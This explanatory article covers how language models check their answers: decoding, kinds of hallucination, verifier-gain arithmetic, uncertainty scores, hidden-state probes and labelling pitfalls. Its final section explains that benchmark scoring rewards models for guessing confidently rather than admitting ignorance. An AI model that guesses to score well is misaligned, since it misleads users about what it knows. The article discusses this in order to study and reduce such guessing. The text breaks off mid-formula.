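# How language models check their answers: factuality checking, self-evaluation and reflection at inference time

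## How a language model produces an answer, and what a check can do

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns from a very large body of writing. It answers a question by writing text that is likely to come next. This text is often correct, but it can also contain an invented court case or a sum with a dropped digit, written as fluently as the rest. Developers therefore add checks at inference time, when the trained model is producing an answer. Some checks use only the model itself, while others use a second model, a search engine or a program that runs code. Any check can miss a wrong answer or make a right one wrong, so its value depends largely on how often it does either.

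### From scores to words

Models read and write in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of them. For the text so far, the network computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

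Here $z_i$ is the raw score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, a number that the developer sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a simplified example in which a customer-support program has to handle a refund request and its vocabulary has only four tokens, with scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Next token | Probability at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
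|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask for clarification | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token, here the order lookup. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the program sometimes denies the refund. With the same scores, it does so about once in fifty runs at temperature 1 and about once in thirteen at temperature 2. Developers usually find a suitable temperature by trial and error, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods.

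They can also exclude the least likely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold, so the set is smaller when one token is much more likely than the rest and larger when many have similar probabilities. With a threshold of 0.8 and a temperature of 1, only the lookup and the escalation remain in the toy case, so the chance of a denial is zero.

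The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the computation. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $9.5 \times 10^{93}$ continuations of twenty tokens. A single different draw early on can change everything after it, which is why the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next.

Nothing in this loop compares a statement with a fact. A token gets a high probability because it fits the text so far, given what the network learned in training. Fit and truth go together often enough to make the models useful, but a lower temperature is no help where the likeliest token is the wrong one; the model then just repeats its mistake more reliably. (Even greedy decoding does not guarantee identical answers from a hosted service. The computers process many customers' requests together, the mix can shift the scores very slightly,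 and where two tokens are nearly tied that is enough to flip the choice.)

Most current models also write a lot of text before the answer that the user sees. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, the model uses this text to restate the problem, try approaches, check intermediate results and abandon paths that fail. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written for the GPT-5.5 generation, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per answer. Neither company releases the raw reasoning. Developers can get a summary, which at Anthropic comes from a different model, but they pay for the full reasoning whether or not they see any of it. They cannot turn reasoning off on several Claude models, including Opus 5.5.

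A current model has therefore often checked its work before anyone else can. Someone who wants to inspect that first check can read only the summary of the hidden text. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the model generates the hidden text in the same token-by-token loop as the visible answer, so a mistake in it becomes part of the text from which the model continues.

### Three ways to be wrong

A model's errors are usually called hallucinations, meaning statements presented as fact that are false or that the cited source does not support. This definition covers two kinds of failure that need different checks, and it omits a third.

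A statement can be grammatical and consistent with itself but false about the world. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "Parisian Tiger" hunted to extinction in 1885, an animal that never existed. To catch the error, a checker has to know something about tigers or look it up. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) says more generally that judgements of factuality need an outside reference.

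A statement can also lack support in the text that the model was supposed to use. Suppose a model summarizes an article reporting that the American drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but writes that the regulator rejected the vaccine. A checker needs only the article to find this error. A detail that the article never mentions is also unsupported, even if it is true.

*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) includes a case where these two standards conflict. The source text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998. The answer passes a fact-check because it is correct, but it fails a check against the source. The fact-check is more useful if the reader is curious about Google, and the source check is more useful if a lawyer has asked what the document states.

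The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) found that some researchers measured "factuality" against the world and others measured it against the source. It proposed using "factuality" only for agreement with the world and calling agreement with the source "faithfulness". Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023) made this distinction the main division for language models in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, and later surveys mostly follow them.

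The remaining kind of error is wrong reasoning. A schoolchild who simplifies 16/64 by striking out both sixes gets the right answer, 1/4, by an invalid step, and a model can do the same. More often the bad step leads to a wrong result. *HAD* (2025), which presents models trained to detect hallucinations, classifies contradictions and flawed reasoning inside an answer under faithfulness, while *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) treats logical inconsistency as a separate subtype. The labels are still unsettled. "Extrinsic hallucination" in particular means an addition that the source cannot confirm in some papers and a gap in the model's knowledge in others. For someone building a check, the labels matter less than what information the checker needs. Detecting false claims about the world requires outside knowledge, and detecting unsupported claims requires the source text. A bad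 inference can in principle be found in the steps themselves, provided that they are written out.

### Where a check can sit

A check can act as early as the choice of each token. The decoder can rule out some tokens before it samples one, as in grammar-constrained decoding, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes as limiting the vocabulary to tokens that keep the output valid under a given format. This can ensure that a program expecting a date gets one, but the date may still be wrong, because the rule concerns only form and a check at this point has only the unfinished text to work with.

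A model can also check its work while it is still reasoning. It writes an intermediate result, writes that it should verify it, and goes over the step again. Text in which a model re-examines something it has already written is called reflection. Correcting a mistake at this stage takes little work because no answer depends on the faulty step yet. However, the model that made the mistake is also the one that checks for it. If it miscounted because of something it learned wrongly, it may well miscount again. Errors that the generator and the checker tend to make on the same items are called correlated errors, and they limit what any check can catch when the two are alike.

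Once the draft is finished, a verifier can judge it as a whole. The verifier can be the same model given a new instruction, another model, a scorer trained for the purpose (a discriminator) or an ordinary program. It receives the question and the answer and returns a verdict or a score. A single verdict is enough for a sum or a chess move.

Long answers are harder to check because one verdict has to cover many claims. If an answer makes twenty claims, each has a 95% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the whole answer is free of error only 36% of the time. A verifier that rejects every answer containing an error would reject nearly two thirds of these answers, along with the many true claims in them. A checker can instead split the answer into atomic claims, which are statements it can judge true or false one by one. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes"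 contains three such claims, about the city, the year and the prizes. The checker can then remove a wrong year and keep the rest, though this takes three checks instead of one.

A failed check helps the user only if the system acts on it. The simplest option is to resample, which means drawing a new answer and checking that one. Systems usually cap the number of tries. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) allowed ten and kept the last answer if the verifier had accepted none. The system can instead ask the model to revise its answer. The model may have outside feedback, such as a search result or a failed software test, or it may have only its own judgement, which papers call intrinsic self-correction. The system can also deliver the answer with the doubtful part flagged. Finally, it can abstain and withhold the answer, which prevents the error but leaves the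 user with nothing.

### Counting what a verifier gains

If a model answers 1,000 questions and is right 60% of the time, it gives 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones. A verifier's true-accept rate is the share of right answers it accepts, and its false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the true-accept rate is 90%, the verifier accepts 540 right answers and rejects 60. A lenient verifier with a false-accept rate of 50% also accepts 200 wrong answers, while a strict one with a rate of 10% accepts 40.

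| Verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 600 | 400 | 60% | 0 points |
| Lenient | 540 | 200 | 73% | 13 points |
| Strict | 540 | 40 | 93% | 33 points |

The share of accepted answers that are right is the verifier's precision. With $p$ for the model's accuracy, $t$ for the true-accept rate and $f$ for the false-accept rate,

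$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

and the gain, a measure that Lu and colleagues introduced as verifier gain, is precision minus $p$.

The row for the verifier that accepts everything shows why accuracy is a poor guide. This verifier is 60% accurate because it accepts all 600 right answers, even though it examines nothing. With a model that is right 95% of the time, it would be 95% accurate. Its gain is zero in both cases. Any verifier that accepts right and wrong answers at equal rates, such as a coin toss, also has zero gain, and one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones has negative gain.

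Precision is easier to work out in odds. The odds that one of the model's answers is right are 600 to 400, or 1.5 to 1. Keeping only the answers a verifier accepts multiplies these odds by $t/f$. For the strict verifier, that factor is 9, which gives odds of 13.5 to 1, or a precision of 93%. For the lenient one, it is 1.8, which gives 2.7 to 1, or 73%. Both verifiers accept right answers at the same rate, so the difference in precision comes entirely from how many wrong answers they accept.

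The precision a verifier achieves depends on how often the model is right, as well as on this factor. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the strict verifier raises precision to 99.4%, a gain of 4.4 points out of a possible 5. Per 1,000 answers, it rejects 95 right ones and 45 wrong ones, so most of the answers it rejects are right. On questions so hard that the model is right 5% of the time, only 32% of the answers the same verifier accepts are right.

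The results also depend on what the system does with rejected answers. If it abstains, the strict verifier delivers 580 answers, 40 of them wrong, and leaves 420 questions open. If it resamples, it can fill those gaps, and the accuracy of the delivered answers can approach the precision, but only if the model has a fair chance of getting each question right. Suppose the model's 60% accuracy comes from 600 questions it always gets right and 400 it always gets wrong. Precision on the first pass is still 93%. But resampling until the verifier accepts an answer to every question ends with 400 wrong answers, as many as without a verifier, because each new wrong answer gives the verifier another chance to accept one by mistake. Real models fall somewhere between this case and one where the model has the same chance of getting each question right.

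Revision needs a different count, because it alters answers instead of selecting them. A revision can turn a wrong answer into a right one or a right answer into a wrong one. (It can also replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy where it was.) If it repairs a share $u$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $v$ of the right ones,

$$\text{net change in accuracy} = (1-p)\,u - p\,v$$

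Suppose revision corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers but makes 10% of its right answers wrong. If the model was right 60% of the time, revision adds 8 percentage points to its accuracy and removes 6, a net gain of 2. If it was right 90% of the time, revision adds 2 points and removes 9, a net loss of 7. A method may therefore lower accuracy even when a paper reports that it corrected errors, and this is more likely when the model was already accurate.

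In this example, accuracy rises more if a verifier first selects which answers to revise. If only the answers that the strict verifier rejects go back to the model, it revises 60 right answers and 360 wrong ones. At the same rates of repair and damage, 72 wrong answers become right and 6 right answers become wrong, so accuracy rises by 6.6 points instead of 2. With the lenient verifier, it rises by 3.4 points, because half of the wrong answers are never sent back for revision.

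## Uncertainty signals from the model itself

The most readily available verifier is the model that wrote the answer. It computes probabilities and other internal values as it writes, and a developer can ask it further questions or sample more answers. Researchers have developed four kinds of uncertainty score, based on the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, the model's own judgment of the answer, the agreement among repeated samples, and the network's internal state. None of these scores requires looking anything up during the check.

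A doubt score becomes a verifier once someone sets a threshold and rejects every answer that scores above it. Each threshold gives different true-accept and false-accept rates, so papers usually compare signals by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which covers all thresholds. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher doubt score than a randomly chosen right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1.

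AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. Calibration is how closely the scores match actual accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. A bin with an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 75% has a gap of 15 percentage points. Calibration matters to a user who reads "90% sure", but good ordering is enough for a system that only needs to pick out its most doubtful answers.

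### The probability of the written tokens

This signal costs almost nothing, because the network has already computed a probability for every token it wrote. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. The product shrinks with every added token, however, so long answers would always look doubtful. The common remedy is to average the logarithms over the $N$ tokens:

$$\text{mean log-probability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

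Here $x$ is the question, $s_i$ is the token at position $i$ and $s_{<i}$ is everything written before it. Many papers report perplexity, which is the exponential of the negative of this average. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) write in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that averaging has had some success in practice but has little theoretical justification.

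Averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty about a fact. In a sentence of ten tokens, nine might have a probability of 99% and the tenth, the last part of a year, only 20%. The geometric mean is about 84% per token, so the sentence looks fairly safe even though the one token that determines the year was unlikely.

A second problem is that a model can word the same answer in several ways. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" split the probability among them, so each can look unlikely even when the model would name Paris every time. A low token probability may therefore mean that the model has no firm answer, or only that there are many ways to phrase the same answer.

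### Asking the model about its answer

A developer can also ask the model whether its answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this at Anthropic on models with up to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. Their prompt repeats the question, adds the proposed answer, and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. They took the probability the model gave to (A) as its confidence and called this P(True).

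The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school word problems, Python functions and guessing the last word of a passage. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall, and this gap widened with model size. Calibration depended heavily on the prompt. P(True) mostly stayed close to 50% whatever the answer when the prompt had no worked examples, but was reasonably well calibrated when it had twenty.

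Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size could tell right answers from wrong ones more easily when the answers came from smaller models than when the answers were their own. This is to be expected, since a model tends to generate answers to which it already assigns high probability. Its errors in checking are therefore correlated with its errors in answering, which limits any self-check.

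When the prompt first showed the model five of its own sampled answers and then asked about one of them, the model's judgement improved significantly on short-answer tasks and less on code and word problems. In multiple-choice tests, replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered both accuracy and calibration, and the largest model chose that option too rarely. It was much better at comparing specific answers than at concluding that all of them were wrong.

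An even simpler method is to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. Kadavath and colleagues tried training their models to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" in steps of ten percent, but they saw no major gains in early experiments and moved on to other methods.

These results come from models that had only been through pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Chatbots are trained further, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model to give responses that people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues ran one quick experiment on such a model and found its probabilities far too extreme. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the calibration on three tests. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might harm calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix, and current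 models have had much more of it than theirs had.

### Agreement among repeated samples

If a model samples its answer at random, sampling again shows how much the first answer depended on chance. Self-consistency, a method from 2022, samples several solutions to a problem and keeps the most common final answer. The share of samples that reach that answer can serve as a confidence score. Counting identical answers works directly for numbers and multiple-choice letters, but not for longer text such as biographies, because two biographies of the same person are unlikely to match word for word.

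*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) checks each sentence of a passage against other passages that the model wrote for the same prompt. A sentence is probably true if the other passages support it, and suspect if they contradict it or leave it out. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) lists five ways to make the comparison: similarity of word representations, shared word sequences, questions whose answers should agree, a model trained to detect entailment and contradiction, and a prompt to a language model. Prompting worked best but took a lot of computation. SelfCheckGPT beat the baselines at both sentence and passage level on a test set of 238 passages, mostly about individual people. All of them were written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, so the result is limited evidence of how well the method works on other subjects or newer models.

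Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a single number for a question. Their method, semantic entropy, has three steps. The model first samples a set of answers, ten in the main experiments, at temperature 1. A second model then sorts them into groups with the same meaning. It puts two answers in one group if each entails the other given the question, so "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" go together. The last step computes the entropy over the groups:

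$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x)=\sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x)$$

The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of all the wordings $s$ that express it. Because the method can add up only the wordings it has sampled, it rescales the totals for the sampled meanings to sum to one. When token probabilities are unavailable, a discrete version instead uses the share of samples that express each meaning, and the researchers found that it performed about as well.

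Take ten samples that fall into meanings of 7, 2 and 1. The entropy is

$$-(0.7\ln 0.7+0.2\ln 0.2+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.25+0.32+0.23=0.80$$

The unit is the nat, which goes with the natural logarithm. Other splits give these values:

| How ten samples divide by meaning | Semantic entropy | Share of the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 nats | 100% |
| 5, 5 | 0.69 nats | 50% |
| 7, 2, 1 | 0.80 nats | 70% |
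| ten different meanings | 2.30 nats | 10% |

The middle rows show that entropy and a vote can disagree. The 7–2–1 split is more uncertain than the other by entropy because it has a third meaning, but less uncertain by vote because its largest group has a larger share of the answers. Semantic entropy also scores the question rather than each answer, so in the 7–2–1 case an answer from the group of seven gets the same 0.80 as the answer in the group of one.

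The top row is the most serious case. Ten samples that all give the same answer have an entropy of zero, whether that answer is true or false. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not catch errors that the model repeats consistently. They aim it at what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that another random sample would have given a different answer. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, for instance, a model named the correct protein variant in some samples and a neighbouring one in others.

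The grouping step can fail too. One test question was when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers were 1998 and others were 1 October 1998. The method put the year and the full date into separate groups, so it indicated uncertainty even though all the answers agreed.

The main test of semantic entropy used six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and 400 questions from each of five sets (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple arithmetic word problems). Some of the sets come with source passages, but the models weren't given these because they made too few mistakes to study when they had them. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True) with worked examples in the prompt.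 Grouping the same samples by meaning therefore raised the AUROC by about 0.10. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the ranking might not hold for much stronger models.

An AUROC of 0.79 still means that if one right and one wrong answer are picked at random, the right one gets the higher uncertainty score about one time in five. The signal also takes a lot of computation, since each question requires ten extra answers and a round of comparisons.

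### Probes that use the network's hidden states

A network's hidden states are the long lists of numbers it computes at every token on the way from input to output. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is right. Training a probe requires labelled examples, but running it adds very little computation to each answer. It also needs access to the hidden states, which customers of a closed service do not have.

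In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues built a predictor similar to the probe. They added an output to the network and trained it, together with the rest of the model, to predict from the question alone whether the model would answer correctly. For each training question, they sampled 30 answers and recorded how many were right. After training on trivia, the AUROC was 0.864 on new trivia questions, but 0.624 on school word problems and 0.606 on the last-word task. Adding three more kinds of task to the training data raised the last-word score to 0.853 and the word-problem score to 0.752, even though the training data still included no word problems. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simpler classifier on the final hidden state, which also did worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions. Even on matching sets, it averaged only 0.687.

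Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, moved the probe from whole answers to single tokens. Their target is invented entities, such as names, dates and citations that do not exist or do not belong. For each token $i$ the probe computes

$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state near the top of the network, $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. An entity gets the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002" perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and the maximum picks that out where an average would bury it.

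Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, labeled entities in long answers as supported or not. Obeso and colleagues trained on about 25,000 answers, using both the plain linear probe and a version with extra trainable weights spread through the network (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA). The table gives AUROC values for both versions on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta.

| Signal | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Competition maths |
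|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Next-token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes were not trained on the medical and mathematical questions, so they carry over to new material better than their predecessors did. All three uncertainty measures are weaker on long answers than on trivia. In a separate experiment on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, probes transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Probes trained only on short answers stayed about 0.10 behind on long ones, while probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 on short ones.

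Even with an AUROC of 0.90, the LoRA probe makes many errors at a usable threshold. When it wrongly flags 10% of the genuine entities in long factual answers, it catches 72% of the invented ones. If one entity in ten is invented, then out of 1,000 entities the probe flags 72 of the 100 invented ones and 90 of the 900 genuine ones, so most of its flags are wrong. Obeso and colleagues also let the probe interrupt the model on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping the model at high probe scores raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, a tradeoff they call impractical for real use.

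Their labels are also imperfect. A human annotator agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 sampled entities. When the researchers planted 904 known errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages, the labelling procedure found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the entities they had left unchanged. The method also does not target false relations between real entities, such as "Marie Curie was born in Paris."

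The probes' scores do not establish what the probes detect. A probe trained on one model's answers scored only 0.02 to 0.04 lower when it judged another model's text. In that case, the hidden states come from a model that read the text but did not write it, so the signal cannot be only the writing model's uncertainty. It may reflect general knowledge about the world, which would be welcome, or the way invented details tend to be worded.

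*PARALLAX* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a probe gains anything from the hidden states beyond what the surface text provides. For every probe result above 0.85 on Llama-3.3-70B, it resamples the test set a thousand times to see whether the score is stable, shuffles the labels to check that the score falls to about 0.5, and compares the probe with a baseline that uses only the surface text. It treats a gap of less than 0.05 over that baseline as a warning that the hidden states may be adding nothing. Obeso and colleagues list perplexity, two kinds of entropy and a self-evaluation prompt as their baselines. None of these is a classifier trained on the text alone, so it remains unclear whether their probes gain anything from the hidden states.

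### How weak labels inflated the scores

Calculating an AUROC requires test answers that are already labeled right or wrong. When there are thousands of answers, researchers usually automate the labeling. For years the standard method was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. In a common setup, an answer that scores below 0.3 counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital city of France is Paris", only one of the answer's seven words matches, so the ROUGE-L score is 0.25 and the correct answer is labeled a hallucination.

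*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) measured how this affects published results. It scored the same detection methods on answers from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, once against labels from ROUGE-L and once against labels from GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge. The table shows AUROC on questions from real Google searches. Eigenscore and effective rank are computed from the model's hidden states.

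| Signal | Mistral, ROUGE-L labels | Mistral, judge's labels | Llama, ROUGE-L labels | Llama, judge's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Eigenscore | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Effective rank | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.63 |

Changing the labels also changes which method ranks first. For both models, it is effective rank under word overlap and semantic entropy under the judge. The paper's headline drop of 45.9% is for perplexity on Mistral, which fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That figure divides the loss by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the drop is 31%. Averaged over all three question sets, however, perplexity and semantic entropy on Llama scored very slightly higher with the judge's labels.

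Length explains most of the inflation. ROUGE-L penalises long answers regardless of content, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the threshold. Any doubt score that rises with length will therefore match the labels even if it detects no falsehoods. Eigenscore correlated with answer length at 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral. Padding Mistral's answers by repeating the same sentences four times raised one detector's AUROC from 0.852 to 0.964.

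Wrong answers did tend to be longer, even by the judge's labels. With example answers in the prompt, the average length of ten samples reached an AUROC of 0.72 on Llama and 0.71 on Mistral. Semantic entropy, which also needs a model to group the samples by meaning, reached 0.77 and 0.73.

The judge is clearly more accurate than ROUGE-L at flagging wrong answers. Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample that deliberately included many on which the two methods disagreed. Both methods flagged 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong, but 74% of the answers flagged by the judge were actually wrong, compared with 40% for ROUGE-L. Including so many disagreements makes both methods look worse than they would on ordinary answers. Farquhar and colleagues had validated their automatic labels against human judgements, which makes their figure of 0.790 more reliable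 than most from that period.

*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that choosing the labelling method to favour a particular detector can move that detector into the top three. Researchers have only partly changed how they label answers. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) still uses ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5, while *DRIFT* (2026) rejects string matching as unreliable and uses labels from GPT-4o. *OpenHalDet* (2026) evaluates sixteen detection methods under one protocol and reports their running time, including preparation and training, separately from their AUROC.

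### Long answers

Most of these tests used answers of a sentence or less, where one score per answer makes sense. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (February 2026), Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues compared sampling methods on answers of several paragraphs. They asked five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and Llama 4 Maverick) for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. For each prompt, the model wrote one answer to be checked and ten more for comparison. A language model split the first answer into about 25 atomic claims and graded each against the relevant Wikipedia article.

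The simplest scorer compares each claim with the ten other answers and averages the probability that they entail it:

$$\text{confidence}(s)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}p_e(y_j,s)$$

Here $s$ is the claim, $y_j$ is one of the $m$ other answers, and $p_e$ is an entailment model's estimate of the probability that $y_j$ implies $s$. More elaborate methods build a network of claims and answers and measure how central each claim is in it. The long-answer version of semantic entropy turns each claim into a question, has the model answer it several times, and measures how much the answers agree.

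Across ten combinations of model and topic, the best AUROC for claims ranged from 0.67 to 0.80, and the simple average was always the best method or within 0.01 of it. Turning claims into questions worked poorly, with top scores between 0.56 and 0.65. For example, one claim was that the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor. "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers, so samples can disagree without any being wrong, while "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues got better results with this approach on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies, but those claims were larger and often contained several facts.

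Scoring whole sentences was harder than scoring claims, partly because sentences mix true and false statements, and no method scored above 0.716 on them. Taking more samples helped up to about five, but hardly at all after that. Having models state their confidence in a claim worked better than the question method but worse than the comparison with other answers. Token probability, averaged over a whole biography, had a correlation with accuracy of about 0.5 for the two GPT models but 0.03 for the two Gemini models, so a developer cannot assume that a signal that works on one company's model will work on another's.

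Few scorers were well calibrated. Their expected calibration error on individual claims rarely fell below 0.1, so the scores can rank claims but do not work as probabilities. All five models predate 2026, and calibration figures for the newest models are hard to find.

Ranking claims by certainty is enough for filtering, though. In biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, deleting the less certain half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. Of every 100 claims, the filter keeps about 45 true and 5 false ones and deletes about 27 true and 23 false ones. The filtered biography therefore loses more than a third of its true claims.

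### Why models guess

These signals would be less necessary if models gave no answer when they had no basis for one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary training leads models to guess, for separate reasons in each of its two stages.

For pretraining they prove a bound. Divide all plausible texts into valid ones, $V$, and errors, $E$. Now imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items come from the training data, which the proof takes to be free of errors, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The model takes this test by a simple rule: it accepts a text if its own probability for that text exceeds $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. This is the token-probability signal with a fixed threshold. If $err_{iiv}$ is the share of test items that the rule gets wrong, the rate at which the model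 generates errors satisfies

$$err \;\ge\; 2\,err_{iiv}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

A numerical example shows how the proof works. Suppose the rule accepts 10% of the errors and rejects 20% of the valid texts, which makes $err_{iiv}$ 15%. Each accepted error has a probability above $1/|E|$, so the model must generate these errors at least 10% of the time. The rejected 20% of the training text has low probability under the model. A calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output into that low-probability region, and $\delta$ measures how far it departs from this. Each valid text in the region has a probability of $1/|E|$ or less, so valid texts make up at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's output there, and the rest must be errors. This fraction is small because there are far fewer valid texts than errors. In total, the model errs at least 30% of the time, minus $|V|/|E|$ and $\delta$.

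For birthdays, the first correction is only about half a percent, because each person has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues show that a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its training loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down, so pretraining should keep $\delta$ small. This fits a chart they reprint from OpenAI, in which GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

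A second theorem covers facts that follow no pattern. For these facts, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound is lower by $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. This correction is almost 12 percentage points for a million examples and about half a point for a billion, so the bound is useful only for large collections. The theorem extends an earlier one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which left out prompts and the option of not answering. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier bound gives no information once the training corpus is large enough, unless one assumes something about how evenly probability spreads over the facts.

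The theorem does not make errors inevitable. A program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never errs, but it is not calibrated in the theorem's sense because its output looks nothing like the training text. The bound applies to pretrained models, and the chatbots people use have been trained further.

The theory fits what these signals can and cannot catch. A calibrated model that has not learned someone's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, so repeated samples will disagree. Kalai and colleagues asked the chatbot DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Semantic entropy would flag that disagreement. But when the training data repeats a misconception many times, the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, and the agreement makes that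 answer look more reliable. The theorem also does not show that models can recognise their own mistakes. Its test uses random errors, and Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's own errors are harder for it to recognise.

The argument about the second stage is that benchmarks reward guessing. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a 1% chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine grade this way, and the tenth gives only partial credit for admitting ignorance. A developer who tunes a model for high scores will therefore get a model that guesses. Web search does not remove the incentive, because a guess can still earn a point when the search finds nothing.

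Their remedy is to print a confidence target $t$ in each question and to deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a probability $c$ of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

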